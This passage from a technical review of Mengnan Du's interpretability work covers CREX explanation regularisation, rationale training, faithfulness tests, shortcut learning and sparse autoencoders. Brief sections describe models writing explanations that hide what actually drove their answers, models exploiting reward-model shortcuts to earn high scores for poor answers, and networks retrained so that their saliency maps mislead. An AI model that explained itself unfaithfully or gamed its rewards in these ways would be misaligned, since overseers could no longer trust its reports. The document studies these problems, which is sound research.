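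Du and colleagues also tested the film classifiers on data from other sources. They used 50,000 reviews from Kaggle, a site that hosts datasets, and Polarity, a set of 10,662 single sentences. For the beer classifiers, they removed sentences containing words such as "taste" or "aroma" from the test reviews. One comparison method omits the explanation penalty and adds the rationales to the training set as extra texts.

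| Test data | Network | Ordinary training | Rationales as extra texts | CREX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | CNN | 74.3% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| | LSTM | 73.6% | 73.9% | 75.7% |
| | Self-attention | 74.7% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| Polarity | CNN | 60.7% | 63.1% | 63.2% |
| | LSTM | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| | Self-attention | 64.8% | 65.3% | 65.7% |
| Altered beer reviews | CNN | 92.1% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
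| | LSTM | 91.5% | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| | Self-attention | 91.0% | 90.9% | 91.2% |

CREX beats ordinary training in all nine rows, but adding the rationales as training texts often achieves much of the same gain. For the CNN on Polarity, adding them accounts for 2.4 of the 2.5 points. The explanation penalty itself seems to matter most on Kaggle, where CREX beats this simpler method by almost two points for the CNN and the LSTM but trails it by 0.6 points for the self-attention model. The paper does not report how much the three runs varied, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

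The gains on beer, between 0.2 and 0.8 points, amount to 3 to 14 of the 1,700 test reviews. Removing the sentences about taste and smell gives a better measure of how much each network relies on them. The CNN then loses 2.8 points of accuracy after ordinary training and 1.5 after CREX, which is the kind of reduction the method should produce. The self-attention model loses 3.3 points after either kind of training.

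Further runs with the CNN on film reviews tested how much annotation CREX needs. With 500 rationales, accuracy on the two outside datasets was about as high as with all 1,500. With no rationales, only the sparsity penalty applied, yet accuracy on Kaggle was still 1.4 points higher than with ordinary training, a third of the full gain. This is surprising because the penalty's weight is tiny. A sentence's score cannot exceed 1, so for a review of 40 sentences the penalty adds at most 0.0004 to the loss. Some of the 1.4 points may therefore be variation between runs.

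Marking irrelevant words as evidence in as little as 10% of cases clearly reduced accuracy on the outside data, while deleting parts of the rationales had much less effect. Training took 18.1 minutes instead of 2.5, a difference described in the paper as "slightly slower", but the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

### Does better agreement mean better reasons?

The credibility results are weak evidence that training changed which parts of the input the networks relied on, because Du and colleagues measured credibility with the same deletion scores that they penalised in training, and also used credibility to choose their settings. A lower divergence mainly shows that the optimisation worked. Accuracy on new data is more independent evidence, since training did not directly reward it.

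Du and colleagues report a positive correlation between credibility and accuracy on outside data, but their figures are mixed. When they trained the CNN with only the first loss, its divergence was 2.27 and its Kaggle accuracy was 76.7%. With only the second loss, the divergence was worse, at 2.37, but accuracy was higher, at 77.6%. On Polarity, the order was reversed.

A stronger test would plant a misleading cue in the training data and check whether the penalty stops the network from using it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had already done this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Du and colleagues do not cite. *Right for the Right Reasons* penalizes the gradient of the network's log probabilities with respect to each input feature that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. This penalty is similar to CREX's first loss but uses gradients instead of deletions.

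In one experiment, Ross and colleagues added a grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. Penalising gradients in the squares raised test accuracy to about the 96% that the same network achieves without the squares. Here the penalty must have changed what the network used, because nothing else explains the recovery.

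They also warn against choosing the penalty's strength by validation accuracy, because validation data often contain the same misleading cues as the training data. They advise making the label loss and the explanation loss roughly equal in size. Du and colleagues chose λ₁ partly by accuracy on reviews from the same source as the training set, which may have favoured settings that left some shortcuts in place.

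But penalising explanations can also make them worse. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) combined a label loss with an explanation loss, as CREX does, but used them to make saliency maps misleading. They retrained standard image classifiers until the maps marked the edge of every picture, wherever the object was. In another version, the map for "elephant" marked a fire engine. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about two percentage points. Training against one explanation method often changed the maps from other methods too, so agreement between methods does not rule out manipulation.

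Heo and colleagues targeted gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, not deletion scores. Deletion scores are probably harder to manipulate because they measure the network's output, although the film-title example shows that they can miss evidence that occurs twice. Their results show that a network can keep nearly all its accuracy while its explanations change completely. CREX's unchanged test accuracy is therefore compatible with either a real or a superficial change in what the network uses.

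### Later tests of explanation regularisation

*ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared many versions of explanation regularisation on a transformer. Like Du, they found little change on the original test data and larger gains on other datasets. When they trained on short film reviews and penalised gradient-times-input scores that departed from the rationales, accuracy rose from 92.1% to 94.6% on Yelp and from 89.8% to 95.5% on long film reviews. But the results depended heavily on the explanation method and loss, and one combination reduced accuracy on the long reviews to 74.7%.

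They also tried replacing the rationales with a published list of sentiment words, marking every word in a review that appeared on it. This worked about as well, scoring 95.8% on the long reviews. The benefit may therefore come from directing the network towards sentiment words in general, rather than from annotators' specific reasons for each label. For tasks like this one, a word list would make most of the annotation unnecessary.

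*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) is the most direct challenge to CREX's reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues trained a transformer on film reviews with a penalty on its top-layer attention, and also measured its explanations with methods that training had not penalised. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the attention weights' score for picking out marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6. But the score for DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, stayed at about 58. Training had changed the top layer's attention without much affecting which words the network relied on.

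The penalised networks still did slightly better on other datasets. On long film reviews, for example, their average score (macro-F1, which counts both classes equally) rose from 91.0 to 93.1. The networks showed little sign of relying more on the marked words, so that cannot easily explain the improvement. Over 15 runs, much of it came from fewer runs doing very badly on new data. Du's results are averages of only three runs, so one bad run can shift them considerably.

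Ferreira and colleagues then required close agreement with the rationales, this time for a measure that combines attention across all layers. DecompX's score rose to 76.9, so the network was now relying more on the marked words. But the network's score on the long film reviews fell to 89.6, below that of ordinary training, and it also did worse on the three other outside datasets. If the case for CREX were right, the network should have done better on these datasets.

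Neither result applies directly to CREX. Deletion scores depend on the whole network, so changing one layer would not be enough to satisfy the penalty. In Du's experiments, raising λ₁ above 0.25 sharply reduced accuracy on the other film data, but agreement with the rationales also got worse, so those runs cannot show whether relying too much on marked words caused the drop. It would have helped to test CREX's networks with an explanation method that training had not targeted, such as REAT, which was available for the LSTM.

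Recent studies of transformers have found similarly uneven effects. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) penalised the attention of four models on 14 task settings. Average performance improved in only six to eight of them, depending on the model. The method worked best for BERT, an early transformer, in recognising arguments. Its F1 score rose by 14% on topics absent from the training data but by only 1% on familiar ones. The other three models showed no reliable gain on this task.

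Work on hate speech shows that plausibility and faithfulness can diverge widely. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues trained one of BERT's attention heads to match human rationales. A measure of overlap with the rationales rose from 0.130 to 0.539, while accuracy went from 69.0% to 69.6%. The two tests of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Deleting the highlighted words reduced the model's confidence slightly less than before (0.417 against 0.447), which suggests that the model did not rely on them more heavily. But the highlighted words alone were now enough to support the prediction, which had not quite been true before.

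In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to predict both whether a post was hateful and which words annotators had marked. They then ran the kind of check that the CREX paper lacks, measuring agreement with the annotators using two explanation methods that played no part in training. Agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.58 with integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 with SHAP, so training on rationales can have a small effect beyond the quantity it targets. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.6%, but elsewhere the paper gives 69.2% for ordinary RoBERTa, a discrepancy much larger than the gain.

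### Written rationales in language models

In research on large language models, a rationale is usually a written explanation rather than a set of marked words. Training on such explanations no longer requires a differentiable attribution, because the model can learn to write them like any other text. However, the explanations may still be unfaithful, since a model may write a convincing reason that played no part in its answer.

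Evidence that this training helps is again mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that it improved performance on tasks absent from the training data, particularly for smaller models. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that rationales helped greatly on some difficult tasks, but on simpler ones they helped less or even distracted the model.

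*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) examines reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Reward models trained only on people's verdicts could come to agree with those verdicts more while their stated reasons became less like people's. Adding human reasons to the training raised the models' agreement with human reasons by 12.13% on familiar data but by only 1.4% on data from another source.

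Training on written rationales can reduce the use of a shortcut in some models and increase it in another. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tested whether models that process both images and text treat the mere presence of something related to a message as proof that an image conveys it persuasively. Training on rationales cut the rate of this shortcut in positive answers from 64.57% to 25.74% for Phi, and reduced it for two other models. For Gemma, which had rarely used the shortcut, the rate rose from 1.83% to 4.43%.

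## How Du's later surveys treat the early methods

Du was already surveying the field while he developed these methods. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) discusses guided feature inversion and REAT side by side but does not cite CREX. The survey was revised in 2019 and later appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. Du's 2023 survey of language models covers REAT in one sentence and omits the other two methods, and his 2025 survey of sparse autoencoders cites none of the three.

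### The first survey

Du and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into global ones, which describe what a network has learned in general, and local ones, which explain a single prediction. They sort the local methods designed for neural networks by whether they use gradients, learn masks, or use deep representations, meaning the activity in the network's middle layers. Their only examples of the last kind are guided feature inversion and REAT.

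This grouping combines two very different methods. Guided feature inversion could equally count as a mask method, whereas REAT uses no mask. The survey also omits the methods most similar to each, Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition respectively, although both use the middle layers too.

Du and colleagues argue that using deep representations makes an explanation more likely to reflect the model "under normal operating conditions". By this they mean that the explanation should be faithful to how the model works and should describe its behaviour on ordinary inputs. An accurate account of how a network responds to nonsensical inputs would meet only the first requirement. They warn, for example, that covering part of a photograph with a green patch may give the network new evidence for "grass".

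REAT fully meets the requirement about inputs because it runs the network only on the original text. Guided feature inversion meets it less well because its images are still partly blurred. Using the middle layers does not by itself make either method faithful. REAT's scores add up to the logit even when the split between words is wrong. The main tests of guided feature inversion measured how well its results matched boxes drawn by people.

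In the survey, Du and colleagues describe measuring faithfulness as an open problem. They note that when an explanation looks wrong, it is very hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. One example is REAT's high score for "terribly", which looked like a mistake until Du replaced the word.

The survey ends by proposing that researchers first make explanations more faithful, then use them to help models generalise, and finally develop explanations for ordinary users. CREX fits the second step, because it uses explanations during training to improve accuracy on new data. This placement is an inference, but the survey's vocabulary supports it. Du and colleagues say that users want explanations to be "credible", among other qualities, meaning that they agree with what people already know. For example, someone refused a mortgage would find a poor credit history more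 credible as a reason than being single.

Du's later surveys give two possible causes of low credibility. The explanation may misrepresent the model, or the model may be using the wrong evidence. CREX is meant to fix the second problem, but its penalty cannot distinguish between the two. If the explanation is unfaithful, training may improve the explanation while leaving the model's reasons mostly unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues later found this when they penalised attention in a transformer's top layer. Explanations should therefore be shown to be faithful before they are used to correct a model, but CREX used them for correction before anyone had shown this.

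### The 2023 survey of language models

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023; Du is last author) divides language models by how people adapt them to a task. Fine-tuned models, such as BERT, learn first from raw text and then from labelled examples of one task. Prompted models, such as GPT-4, perform new tasks using instructions or examples in their input.

In their survey, Zhao and colleagues discuss attribution mainly for fine-tuned models and sort the methods into four classes: perturbation, gradients, surrogate models and decomposition. They place REAT under decomposition, as an example of a method that assigns scores directly from the output to the input words. They contrast this approach with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores back one layer at a time. They do not discuss REAT's formula or results.

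Du's later surveys describe many older methods as unsuitable for prompted models. Gradient methods and SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of features, can require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters. The surveys also argue that explaining single predictions is less meaningful when a model reaches its answer by reasoning, and that simple surrogate models cannot capture that reasoning.

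The argument about computation applies to some of Du's methods more than others. Guided feature inversion and CREX are slow, but REAT takes little computation, so its decline has more to do with the move away from recurrent networks. Attribution can still work on large models, as Hong and colleagues later showed by using DePass on a model with seven billion parameters. But a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, so even a fast method produces thousands of explanations for one long answer.

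Zhao and colleagues also criticise leave-one-out deletion, which removes one feature at a time and measures the effect. The method ignores correlations between features. It can fail when a model stays highly confident even after deletions have reduced the input to nonsense. The shortened texts may also be unlike anything in the training data.

All three criticisms bear on CREX, which scores words by deleting text. In an overconfident network, removing any one phrase would barely change the prediction, so every score would be close to zero and the penalty on unmarked words would correct little. CREX's second loss partly addresses this by training the network to become less certain when the whole rationale is missing. Training on shortened texts may also make them less unusual to the network. Zhao and colleagues don't cite CREX, so they don't make this connection.

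Its absence is surprising, because they devote a passage to explanation regularisation. Their main example is *ER-TEST*, the 2022 comparison by Joshi and colleagues. They also describe XMD, which lets users correct a model's explanations and then trains the model to match the corrections. It improved performance on unfamiliar text by up to 18%. Another example, AMPLIFY, generates rationales automatically and puts them into a language model's prompt, so it needs neither annotators nor retraining. It raised accuracy by 10 to 25% on various tasks.

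### Measuring faithfulness

By 2023, researchers had several measures of faithfulness, though the survey shows that these measures often give conflicting results. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highest-scoring words are removed. Sufficiency measures how well those words support the prediction on their own. Another measure is the number of words that must be removed before the prediction changes. An explanation method that ranks best on this measure can rank worst on sufficiency.

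Training CREX maximizes the first term of its second loss, f_y(x) − f_y(x′), which is the comprehensiveness of the human rationale. A high comprehensiveness score would therefore be poor evidence that a CREX network's explanations are faithful, for the same reason that its improved credibility was.

Zhao and colleagues trace these problems to the lack of known correct explanations, and suggest human evaluation and synthetic datasets. Human evaluation is hard to reconcile with a view they cite themselves, that tests of faithfulness should avoid human judgement. Synthetic data is more promising. For example, Bastings and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring words include a shortcut that the model has learned, so the correct answer is at least partly known. The same is true of the arithmetic tasks used to find contextual decomposition's errors.

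A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced randomisation checks, which compare a trained network's explanations with those produced after scrambling its weights. If a saliency map hardly changes, it cannot show much about what the network learned. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) recounts the related objection that an edge detector can produce images that look like saliency maps without using the model or its training data. In response, the paper presents a theory of methods that modify the usual backward calculation of gradients, including layer-wise relevance propagation. Its predictions fit experiments better than those of earlier theories. The theory helps explain why these maps look as they do, but it does not make them faithful to the model.

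Neither the objection nor the reply deals with Du's methods, and his early papers report no randomisation checks. REAT would probably pass, because its scores depend directly on the network's gates and output weights. But the naive score would probably pass too, so a pass would be weak evidence that REAT divides credit correctly. The result for guided feature inversion is harder to predict, because even an untrained convolutional network can respond to edges and contrast, so the method's mask might still highlight the main object.

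The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also doesn't show whether these methods are reliable, because it covers only methods that are both complete and linear. CREX's deletion scores are linear but not complete, because evidence that occurs twice, like the repeated film title, gets almost no score. The mask in guided feature inversion isn't complete either, since its values do not add up to the network's output.

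Du has continued to work on this problem. His publications on dblp include M4 (2023), a benchmark for the faithfulness of attribution methods, and a 2024 paper that places fourteen attribution methods in one mathematical framework.

Written explanations from language models need different tests, because they do not give each word a score. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which every example in the prompt had "(A)" as its correct answer. This pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations did not mention it. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), with Du as a co-author, propose FaithLM, a test that contradicts an explanation's content and checks whether the model's prediction shifts. This tests the model's behaviour directly, but a suggestible model might change its answer even if the stated reason had played no part in the original answer.

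### Shortcut learning

Du's research on shortcuts, cues that predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere, most clearly continues CREX's aim. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), Du, Manjunatha and colleagues measured how strongly each word in a dataset was associated with each label. A few words had strong associations, while a long tail of more informative words had weak ones. Using integrated gradients, the researchers found that the models tended to rely on the top 5% of words and often ignored the tail.

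The choice of integrated gradients is notable because the method had done badly in Du's REAT experiments. It apparently did badly there because he discarded the signs of its scores, which matter less when the question is only whether a model relies on a word. REAT itself could not be used on transformers.

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues also found that models learned shortcuts very early in training. They used both findings to estimate how strongly each training example encourages a shortcut, then trained the model to be less confident on the examples that do so most. This improved accuracy on unfamiliar data without reducing it on familiar data. CREX had the same aim, but in the newer method attribution only helps to diagnose the problem, and the fix adjusts the model's confidence without needing rationales. The accuracy gain also supports the diagnosis, whether or not integrated gradients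 are faithful.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), a survey by Du, He and colleagues, attributes shortcuts to skewed data, model architecture and the training process. It concludes that purely data-driven training is insufficient for high-level language understanding. That conclusion was about the models of 2022 and is weak evidence about current ones. The New Jersey Institute of Technology lists Du as leader of a project on detecting and reducing shortcuts that runs until September 2027.

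Reward models can also rely on superficial cues, and the models they score can get high scores for poor answers by exploiting these cues. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), again with Du as a co-author, propose a remedy called HARVE, which finds directions in the reward model's internal activity that correspond to such cues and removes them from the final layer's weights. For example, if the weights are (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the edited weights are (0, 4), so activity along that direction can no longer affect the score. CREX offers no such guarantee, because a network can satisfy its penalty and still use a shortcut. HARVE's guarantee covers only the directions the researchers have found, so the same cue may still affect the score through others.

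### From words to internal features

HARVE, like much of Du's recent research, works on internal activity rather than on words. This activity is hard to explain neuron by neuron, because one neuron may respond to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over several neurons and each neuron helps represent several concepts.

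A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, with Du as last author, describe the basic design. A small network turns an internal vector z into a much longer list of feature activations h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds z from that list. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

where ẑ is the rebuilt vector and ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The second term favours explanations that use few features. Take the vector (1.2, 1.6) and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two can rebuild the vector with activations of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can do it alone with an activation of 2, so the penalty favours the third. In practice the lists are long. One set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B has up to 128,000 features per layer, 32 times the length of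 the vector it explains.

An explanation that uses features also has to establish what they represent. Words and pixels exist before anyone explains the model, and people can recognise them, but a feature comes from a second trained network and has to be interpreted. Shu and colleagues describe input-based methods, which collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and output-based methods, which find the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. A feature can therefore mislead if its label is wrong or if it has little effect on the answer even when it is active.

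The rebuilt vector also leaves something out. If the class logit is W·z, as in the last layer of Du's recurrent networks, it becomes

W·z = Σᵢ hᵢ(W·dᵢ) + W·b + W·(z − ẑ)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. This is a sum like REAT's, with a term for each feature instead of each word, but it needs a final term for what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. That error can be serious. Shu and colleagues cite a case in which using rebuilt activity reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with only 10% of the computation. REAT leaves no such remainder.

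Autoencoders also resemble guided feature inversion, since both are designed to preserve internal activity while penalising the use of too many parts. But guided feature inversion searches for regions of one image, whereas an autoencoder learns features from billions of tokens and then applies them to any text.

These similarities are inferences from the mathematics. Shu and colleagues instead trace sparse autoencoders to earlier work on sparse coding, which represents data with a few elements from a large learned dictionary. They criticise researchers in the area for overlooking older work on the same problems, but do not mention Du's early methods. They cite the 2023 survey, which cites REAT, so the documented link is indirect. In Wake Forest University's *Opening the Black Box*, the abstract of a talk, Du groups his research on language models under single concepts, multilingual abilities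 and the alignment of text with images.

Du's 2018 survey comes closest to this research in its discussion of global explanations, which doesn't include his own methods. He and his co-authors describe collecting the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron, much as researchers now do for features. They also note that a face-detecting neuron may respond to both human and animal faces, a milder form of the mixing that sparse autoencoders try to undo.

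One practical advantage of features is that researchers can change them and observe the result. Shu and colleagues describe SAIF (2025), another of Du's projects, which found that an instruction to translate corresponds to several features and that activating them made the model translate. This shows that the features can cause the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that they caused it in any particular earlier answer.

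A feature's activation alone is weak evidence of its influence. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), which Shu wrote with Du and three others, therefore introduces GradSAE, which also uses gradients from the model's output to find the most influential features. REAT corrected a similar mistake in the naive score by accounting for forgetting.

Two other recent projects try to improve the labels. SAGE, from Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), proposes several explanations of a feature, designs texts to test them and revises the explanations according to how strongly the feature responds. Its explanations predicted when features would be active more accurately than those of earlier methods. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from outside Du's group, cites SAGE alongside SAIF. SAEExplainer, from He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), uses similar feature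 responses as a reward to train a model that writes the explanations. But a label can predict perfectly when a feature will be active even if the feature has no effect on the model's answer, so such tests cannot replace measuring influence.
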